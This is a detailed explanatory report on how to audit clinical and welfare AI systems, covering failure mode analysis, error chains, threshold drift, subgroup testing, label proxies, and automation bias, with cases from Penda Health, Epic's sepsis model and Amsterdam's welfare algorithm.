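Many teams respond by looking at severity first. They require a plan for every failure that could kill, whatever its risk priority number, and use the number to rank the rest. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar approach for AI in health care, in which auditors name the outcomes that should never occur, comparable to surgery on the wrong limb, before they score anything. The risk priority number is meant to rank the risks of one system and give later audits a baseline. Liu and colleagues warn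 that it does not measure safety and that nobody should set a threshold below which a risk counts as acceptable.

Their worked example is an audit of software that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The auditor scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 but left out detection, because staff could not easily have caught most of the failures, so the detection scores would have been nearly identical. Even on this shorter scale, multiplying the two scores would still give a catastrophe that happens at most once in six months the same rank as a trivial fault that happens several times a day.

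Another weakness of FMEA is that it scores each failure in its own row, and no choice of scale can fix this. A nurse who has walked to seven patients who were well may ignore the eighth alert, and the eighth patient may die, but the severity score of 2 for a false alert covers only the wasted walk.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues built FMEA into a longer procedure with five stages, which they adapted from a framework for internal audits by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues:

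1. In scoping, auditors establish what the system is for and what effect it should have. The hip software's job was to detect fractures so that patients could be admitted to an orthopaedic team and reach surgery sooner.
2. In mapping, they trace the system and the clinical work around it, including existing safeguards, and carry out the FMEA.
3. In artifact collection, they gather the data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model or a way to run new cases through it.
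4. In testing, they look for patterns in the errors.
5. In reflection, they decide whether staff can go on using the system, and under what conditions.

Liu and colleagues count an output as an error if it is wrong or if it is right for a clearly bad reason, since that reasoning is likely to fail later. They call a repeated pattern of errors a failure mode. Their procedure uses three kinds of test to find these patterns.

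In exploratory error analysis, auditors read through the false positives and false negatives to see what they have in common. In the hip audit, many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints, such as bones deformed by Paget's disease. The auditor then labelled every such case in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall.

In subgroup testing, auditors measure performance separately for groups they have reason to worry about. One model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 87% of the time. The AUC was 0.94 among patients with a chest drain and 0.77 among those without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model performed better on patients who had already been diagnosed.

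Adversarial testing means deliberately changing a system's input to see what makes it fail. Researchers who did this to a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the markers that label left and right could each cause errors.

These tests can give misleading results because an auditor who compares many small groups will find some differences by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore advise confirming any suspicious result in a larger sample. They also acknowledge that FMEA has problems with reproducibility and completeness in clinical settings. A bigger limitation for tracing harm is that all three tests examine the system's outputs. The mapping stage covers what clinicians do with those outputs, but an auditor who wants to know how often clinicians act on correct ones has to measure that separately.

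### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows auditors which barriers could protect patients from a failure. Auditors put one dangerous event in the middle, such as "a deteriorating patient has no doctor on the way". They draw lines to its causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, forming the shape of a bow tie, and mark the barriers on each line. At the invented hospital, the nurses' four-hourly checks go on the left because they could prevent the event, and the resuscitation team goes on the right because it could limit the damage.

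The drawing shows any cause that has no barrier in front of it, but it shows less clearly when barriers depend on each other. For example, the four-hourly check and the response to the alert may appear on separate lines even though the same tired nurse is responsible for both.

### A path as a chain of probabilities

Auditors put numbers on a path by estimating the conditional probability that each step succeeds, given what happened at the step before. For the nurses, this is how often they act when a true alert has fired, not how often they act in general.

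The invented hospital's alert fires for 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate. Suppose nurses act on 70% of these true alerts, which leaves 12 patients whose alerts they ignore. Suppose they also find half of the ten missed patients unaided, which leaves 5. In total, nobody acts in time for 17 patients. As a formula:

patients nobody helps = deteriorating patients × [sensitivity × (1 − response) + (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − unaided detection)]

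which here gives 50 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5). The hospital could try to reduce the 17 by improving the software or by improving the response to it.

| | Lost to ignored alerts | Lost to silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% | 13.5 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Response rises from 70% to 85% | 6 | 5 | 11 |

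Improving the alert's sensitivity helps fewer patients than improving how often nurses respond to it. At 90% sensitivity, the alert fires for five more patients, but nurses would have found half of those five anyway, and they ignore 30% of the new alerts, so the net gain is one patient. Even an alert that never missed anybody would leave 15 patients without help. Raising the response rate to 85% gets help to six more patients, because it applies to all 40 who already have an alert.

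The 17 cases are potential harms, not deaths. An auditor could extend the chain to include whether the doctor arrives and whether the treatment works. The 95 false alerts need a separate branch that includes the chances of unnecessary treatment.

### When the numbers depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities along the chain is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. The result can be wrong if an auditor changes one probability and assumes that the others stay the same, as in the table.

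A hospital usually raises sensitivity by lowering the threshold, which also produces more false alerts. Suppose specificity falls from 90% to 80%, so false alerts double from 95 to 190 and nurses start to ignore more alerts. If their response to true alerts drops from 70% to 65%, the number of patients left without help rises from 17 to about 18, despite the higher sensitivity. A drop to just under 68% would cancel the benefit. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, so an auditor should expect some drop.

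People may also find fewer of the cases that trigger no alert when they have alerts to rely on, as happened in the prescribing simulation. If the hospital's nurses found only two of the ten patients without an alert instead of five, the total would be 20.

Barriers can also fail together. Suppose the hospital sends every alert to a second nurse as well, and each nurse ignores 30% of true alerts. If their errors were independent, both would ignore the same alert 9% of the time. But suppose each ignores 50% at night, when the ward is short of staff, and 10% by day, and half the true alerts come at night. Each still ignores 30% on average, but both ignore the same alert 13% of the time. If the hospital assumed independence, it would overestimate how much the second nurse helps, because the same staff shortage affects both.

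Patients can link the steps too. If the alert misses people with faint symptoms, nurses will probably struggle to spot them as well. An auditor can deal with much of this by measuring the later steps again after every change to the earlier ones, and by measuring nights and days separately. For that, the hospital needs records of what staff did after each output. *From model failure to system harm* proposes a checkpoint at each transition, with its own measurements and a named person responsible. When clinicians use the output, for example, the hospital would track how often they follow wrong advice or override the system, and how many outputs they leave unresolved. The paper presents these checkpoints as safeguards to test, since there is limited evidence that such governance reduces harm to patients.

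### Harmful advice at Penda Health

Researchers have measured several steps of a real path at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends a patient's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns advice. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice.

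In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 115 encounters (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major concerns. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of the 115 encounters and partly in 42, so it reached the final documentation in 67. They did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no patients who were harmed as a result.

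The software also prevented errors. In 547 encounters, there were safety concerns about the notes clinicians wrote before consulting it. The risk was lower in 118 of these after the clinicians read its advice. The paper's abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118, but its results section counts 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partly mitigated.

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice, and suggest that harmful guidance was much more likely to influence them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the major concerns, when the team rechecked them, involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, but she has to change her plan to benefit from a correction. If many of the minor concerns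 were similar, the gap may mostly reflect reluctance to change a plan. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice are a better test of whether it attracts them.

The lack of injuries is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small risk. With no injuries among 67 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations during those three months. If harmful advice reached the notes as often as it did in the sample, it did so nearly 1,700 times, and a 4% injury rate would mean about 70 injured patients. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the sample covered only one of the four kinds of request clinicians could make. But reviewers could find no injuries in a sample this size even if dozens of patients in the network had been harmed.

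### Getting clinicians to respond

Penda audited the first version and found many cases in which clinicians ignored correct and useful advice. In January 2025, it introduced a second version that checks the notes automatically as the clinician completes each part. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

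Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this version across 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. Doctors who did not know which visits were in which group then rated a random sample of the notes. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the authors.

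To measure how clinicians responded to alerts, Penda counted the visits they "left in red", where the final check of at least one part of the notes still produced a red alert. It ran the software invisibly for the group without access to calculate the same figure for them. At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, which suggested that many clinicians with the tool were not seeing its alerts or not acting on them. Penda then had respected colleagues coach other clinicians, told each clinician how they compared with their peers, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The share left in red fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

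The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. This resembles the invented hospital, where improving the response to alerts helps more patients than improving the alerts. But Penda also sped up the software and revised its prompts during that first month, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the coaching. The confidence intervals for the two reductions also overlap (−3.0% to 11.1%, and 6.8% to 18.3%).

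Penda's developers had already seen that the number of alerts affects how clinicians respond to them. If the threshold for flagging a problem was too low, clinicians could begin to ignore the alerts. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert made the software check notes that the clinician was still writing, which could trigger another red alert and repeat the cycle. The developers fixed this before the launch. They also relaxed the standard for a complete patient history, because meeting it would have required too large a change in how Penda's clinicians worked.

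One death illustrates why auditors need to measure clinicians' responses to alerts separately. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician in the group with the tool. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Alerts did not reliably appear on screen then, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw these.

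### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the second version in a trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged.

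The researchers also had a panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Most of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice. Even if the panel disapproved of all 232 refusals, 484 unjustified decisions would remain. Since most of the advice was sound, many of these clinicians had probably done some of what the patient needed and left out the rest. If so, a hospital that records each alert only as "accepted" or "overridden" would miss the most common problem.

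The panel reviewed only red alerts, so the 92% doesn't measure how often the software overlooked something. The 2025 study gives some indication, because the doctors who rated the notes found a treatment error in about a third of visits where the software's final verdict on the treatment was green. Doctors often disagree about such errors, so the exact share is uncertain, but a green verdict clearly didn't guarantee good treatment.

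Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the tool made any difference. The adjustment reversed the direction of the small raw difference, possibly because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of patients in the group with the tool and only 9% in the other.

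### Why fewer errors may not show as better outcomes

The trial is consistent with the 2025 finding that clinicians made fewer errors, because most errors in primary care don't lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. The figures in the 2025 study imply that more than half of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, whereas only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many patients have infections that clear up even if the clinician chooses the wrong drug.

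The possible benefit was therefore small. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of them, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or roughly 12 fewer failures among the 4,693 patients in the group with the tool. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because treatment also fails when patients don't take their medicine or the right drug doesn't work.

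Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could pass on what they learned from the tool. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less room for improvement than in a weaker clinic. Two weeks is too short to see the effects of some errors, such as failing to treat high blood pressure.

Patient-reported outcomes can make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that these measures partly reflect whether patients feel they got the medicine they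 wanted.

Care may also have improved less than the notes did. In both studies, doctors judged errors from what clinicians had written, and the software prompts clinicians to write more. In the trial, experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes in the group with the tool. Correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever did not differ detectably between the groups, but that comparison involved only 315 patients, too few to be conclusive.

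The trial's estimate of harm is also imprecise. Seventeen patients in the group without the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 14 in the group with it, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion notes that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and that a lack of difference is not evidence of equal safety. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, but the team decided against extending the trial because of the cost and logistics.

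## When does a misclassification reach a person, and whom does it reach?

A misclassification leads someone either to take an unnecessary action (a false positive) or to miss a necessary one (a false negative). Different people can notice each kind of error, and either can go undetected for minutes or years.

### What each error sets in motion

At the invented hospital, a nurse who answers a false alert usually knows within minutes that it was wrong. But if the doctor orders antibiotics as a precaution, the error is harder to see, because the patient stays well and nobody can tell whether he would have done so without the drug.

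When a system fails to flag a patient, only someone with another reason to look, such as a nurse on her four-hourly round or a visiting relative, can notice the miss. This may take hours on a ward, but other misses take much longer to discover. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, followed patients for at least six months to establish which hip X-rays had come from someone with a fracture. They cite evidence that late diagnosis is associated with longer hospital stays and more deaths.

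In welfare, the person under suspicion is often the first to know about a false positive, because she knows she has done nothing wrong and officials find out only when their investigation ends. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that when the city investigates an application for benefits, officials may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed.

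A false negative can hurt her too, though the harm may come much later. If the city overlooks a mistake in her application and discovers it after paying her, she may have to return the money and fall into debt.

### The same alert at a new site

Suppose the invented hospital installs its alert at a second site, where only 10 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. The alert's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

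| | Original site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 2 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 30% | 7.5% |

Nurses at the new site respond to 107 alerts and find eight patients who need their help. They do almost as much work as their colleagues at the original site for a fifth of the benefit. An auditor who counted only missed patients would conclude that the alert had become safer, because misses fall from ten to two.

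This example changes only the base rate. In practice, a new site has different patients, equipment and habits, so sensitivity and specificity can change as well.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published an external validation, which is a test on patients whose data the developer had not used. That study and several later ones found that the model was poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three validations covering 922,754 cases and gives an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical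 Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

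The 2021 findings still matter because Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were using the original model. The new version also produces many false alarms. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

Base rates alone don't explain the differences between sites. Sepsis was more than twice as common among the patients analysed at the University of Michigan as among those at MetroHealth in Cleveland (4.1% against 1.8%). Flagged patients should therefore have been more likely to have sepsis at Michigan, but 13% of them had it there, compared with 20% at MetroHealth. Specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that begins in hospital, which is more common at specialist centres like Michigan's.

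### A threshold that no longer fits

A system can rank patients well at a new hospital and still miss many who have the condition. This happened with the hip-fracture software that Liu and colleagues used as a worked example of an audit. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained it on 45,786 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and tested it on 400 others, half of which showed a fracture. Its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. At the chosen threshold of 0.62, the software detected 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the other hips.

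The researchers then tested the software on 81 X-rays from Stanford. The AUC was 0.980, but sensitivity at the same threshold fell to 75.0%, so it missed 10 of 40 fractures. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If scores at a new hospital are generally lower, the order can stay the same while many fractures drop below the threshold. Nobody was using the software to treat patients, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that this loss of sensitivity would make it clinically unusable at Stanford.

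Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so a hospital would need to confirm it on new X-rays.

An auditor can look for this problem by running the system at its working threshold on local cases and counting both kinds of error. The auditor needs enough cases whose true outcome someone has established without relying on the system, including cases it did not flag. With only 40 fractures, the true sensitivity at Stanford could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The choice of where to move the threshold then depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

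A locally trained model still needs this test. All four health systems in the Epic study had adjusted the new version to their own patients, yet the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

### Subgroups hidden by the average

The hip software made ten errors on the 400 X-rays, including three on the six X-rays that showed abnormal bones or joints. Liu and colleagues report this as a 50% error rate, but with only six cases, the true rate could be as low as 12% or as high as 88%. The auditor also found this group by reading through the errors, which tends to make its error rate look higher than it would in a fresh sample.

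Oakden-Rayner and colleagues respond that such an audit is meant to discover possible failures, not to prove them statistically. This is reasonable, since even 12% would be almost five times the overall error rate and would justify collecting more cases. They had also checked performance by age, sex and type of fracture and found nothing obviously wrong, but they had no data to check it by race.

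One of the remaining errors was a missed fracture, so badly displaced that a doctor would easily see it. If a doctor still examines every X-ray, she will probably catch errors like this. She is less likely to catch a faint fracture, so the errors that reach patients may be quite different from the ones that look worst in an audit.

An overall result can also hide weaker performance in the subgroup with most of the cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Those patients accounted for only 22% of visits but about three quarters of the sepsis cases.

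The overall figure was higher because the emergency department sent patients home after 68% of visits. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and the model usually gave them lower scores than the patients who did. A hospital that relied on the overall figure would overestimate how well the model detects sepsis among patients ill enough to be admitted. Dividing patients by sex or race would not have exposed this, because the AUC was at least 0.88 in each of those groups.

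Auditors should therefore also test groups defined by how patients enter the hospital. For any subgroup test, they need to know which group each person belongs to and have enough confirmed outcomes in every group.

### A label that stands in for something else

Developers train a model on past cases, each labeled with the answer they want it to predict. The label is often a proxy, something recorded that stands in for what they want to know. If the proxy is poor, the model can predict it accurately and still be wrong about people.

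Sepsis studies usually take their labels from hospital records instead of having doctors review every case. The definition in Wong and colleagues' study requires signs of organ failure, a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated for infection is therefore labeled as not having sepsis. If the model also failed to flag that patient, the study would count the error as a true negative.

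An alert may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large effect unlikely.

Auditors can test a label by applying other definitions to the same scores. Dutta and colleagues did this with three standard definitions of sepsis, which identified 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. An alert could therefore be correct under one definition and a false alarm under another.

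Auditors can also discard every score produced after doctors had begun to act, to check whether the model predicts the illness or follows the doctors' suspicions. Rismani and colleagues feared that the system for preterm infants did the latter. Epic's first version used antibiotics as an input, which may partly explain its poor results. For the second version, Wong and colleagues found that discarding the later scores lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they kept only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first order for lactate, a blood test, as the cut-off. It is therefore still unclear whether the model predicts the illness independently of doctors' suspicions.

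The most direct test is to have experts judge a sample of cases without seeing the label or the score. They need more information than the label provides, such as fuller records or later outcomes. The hip fracture researchers had unusually good evidence because 91% of the fractures in their main validation data were treated with surgery.

Oakden-Rayner (2021) explains in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* that models tend to cope with random labelling errors but perform worse when the errors depend on the type of case. For example, if officials have wrongly suspected one group more often than another, a model trained on their decisions can learn to do the same.

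### Changed input data

Data drift, a change in the data a system receives, can also cause the system to fail at a site where it once worked. The laboratory's new test code at the invented hospital is an example, and a new scanner or a different mix of patients could have the same effect.

To find drift, auditors compare recent inputs with those from the period when the system was tested. They check typical values, the share of values that are missing, and how often the system gives an alert. For this they need dated records of the inputs and a list of changes to equipment and software. They have to wait for outcomes to see whether accuracy has changed. Dutta and colleagues calculated the Epic model's performance every week for five and a half months and detected no drift, but that period is too short to show how the model would perform over several years.

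An accuracy figure can be distorted when patients with missing inputs are left out. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on its sepsis model's scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that a warning would have added little, but a hospital should not expect the model to catch 60% of all sepsis cases.

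### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ran into several of these problems when it tried to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. The city built a model called Smart Check, which calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as her assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The model did not use gender or nationality, though the facts it did use could be correlated with them.

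Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces some of the difficulties to the training data, which came from past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the live pilot, so the model flagged too many people.

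The city wanted needless investigations to fall evenly on different groups, so it compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model's first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality.

Another measure gave the opposite result. Of the Dutch applicants the model flagged, 40% were wrongly flagged, compared with 33% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every definition of fairness, so the city chose the one that reflected the burden on innocent applicants.

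To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose cases had warranted investigation, and more weight to those whose cases had not. They did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared in tests, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

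In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. The groups it wrongly flagged more often had changed again.

| Who or what chose the cases | Nationality flagged wrongly more often | Sex flagged wrongly more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

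In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. But the city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better documented, although they depended on the city to run their tests and return the totals.

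The disagreement about bias may be partly due to sample size. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 96 of the men. If it wrongly flagged women 22% more often, it would have flagged 117 of them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. On those assumptions, the pilot could not establish whether the model discriminated against women.

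Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, officially because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. His decision was reasonable given what the pilot had found, but no model could meet a standard of certainty. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that discrimination can only really be established after it has occurred.

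### Would people have done better?

Stopping the Smart Check pilot returned the decisions to caseworkers, who had their own bias against women and Dutch applicants. More than half of the city's investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that going back to the old process was also a decision.

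This is a good objection to judging a model against perfection, but it does not show that Smart Check was better than the caseworkers. Smart Check apparently had no clear advantage in the pilot. A model can also repeat one mistake across every application in the city, while a caseworker's mistakes affect only the people she assesses. But a model's errors are easier to measure and correct because it applies the same rule each time.

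The result of such a comparison can depend on how researchers score people's answers. In the hip study, a radiologist's answer counted as a fracture only if it was "definitely". When the researchers also counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging", the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.985, much closer to the software's 0.994. The radiologists also had no clinical information about the patients.

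A fair test in Amsterdam would have caseworkers and the model assess the same applications separately. Investigators would then examine every flagged application and a random sample of the rest, without knowing whether the caseworkers or the model had flagged a case. The city did something similar before the pilot, when experts checked the model's choices without consequences for applicants. Accounts of the pilot itself conflict. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with.

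The city would also need to test how caseworkers decide when they can see the model's score, since they may follow it or overrule it. According to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's site, an employee checked each of the model's labels in the pilot. To learn how showing the score affects applicants, the city could randomly assign applications to caseworkers with or without it and compare needless investigations, delayed payments and later debts between the two groups.

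Such a test would have to be much larger than the pilot. If the model wrongly flagged 12% of men and about 14.6% of women, a rate 22% higher, Amsterdam would need about 2,600 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need still more applicants to study smaller groups, such as migrant women. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

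## How does misleading guidance change what people decide?

Misleading guidance is advice that is wrong, incomplete or badly framed and moves a person towards a worse decision. The people who receive it often have the means to check it. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had each application in front of them. Experiments show that many people in this position don't check, and that some check but still accept the bad advice.

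### Four kinds of misleading advice

Suppose the invented hospital adds a line of advice to each alert. The advice could mislead a nurse in four ways.

False advice is factually wrong, as when software recommends fluids that would harm a patient with heart failure. A nurse can discover the error by examining the patient or reading his history.

Advice can also be true but incomplete. The software correctly reports an infection and names an antibiotic that would treat it, but doesn't mention that the patient is allergic to that drug. A nurse who checks each statement on the screen will find nothing wrong.

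The display can make one option look more certain than it is. For example, the software might rate dehydration and heart failure as about equally likely, but show dehydration in a red box and heart failure in small print underneath.

Finally, the nurse can misread sound advice. "Low risk" may mean that the patient is unlikely to deteriorate in the next 12 hours, but she may think it means he is well enough to go home. An auditor who compared the advice with the patient's diagnosis would catch the false advice about fluids but not this misreading. To catch the misreading, the auditor has to ask nurses what they think "low risk" means.

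### Why people who could check often don't

One reason misleading guidance changes decisions is anchoring, the tendency to fix on the first suggestion. A nurse who has just read "dehydrated" may look for a dry mouth but not for swollen ankles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists anchoring and the tendency to favour information that confirms existing beliefs among the mental shortcuts that designers could try to counteract.

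Misleading guidance can sway even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product that did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Radiologists might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often, so a hospital can't use these results to predict how many errors to expect.

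Time pressure makes checking harder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research in which people were especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load. A nurse with four outstanding alerts saves several minutes by accepting one without checking it, and this usually does no harm.

Language models also present their advice in fluent prose. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* assumes that this makes the advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a link between fluent wording and automation bias plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested the link directly.

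The last reason is that once a nurse has read the advice, she can't find out what she would have thought without it. The hospital may believe her judgment is a second, independent opinion when it only repeats the software's advice.

### The nursing experiments

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that measured how much good predictions help people and bad ones hurt them. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the scale ran from 0 to 10, and every case included a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Participants did well if they reported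 high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

The researchers gave participants no AI help on some cases. On others, participants saw a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations that marked the relevant data, or both.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Performance here means how well participants' concern matched the patients' condition, not the share of patients they got wrong. A fall of more than 100% probably means they worried more about stable patients than about those in danger.

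Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the annotations pointed to the data and so should have helped participants notice a bad prediction. Participants followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the data beside it contradicted it. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, both when they helped and when they misled.

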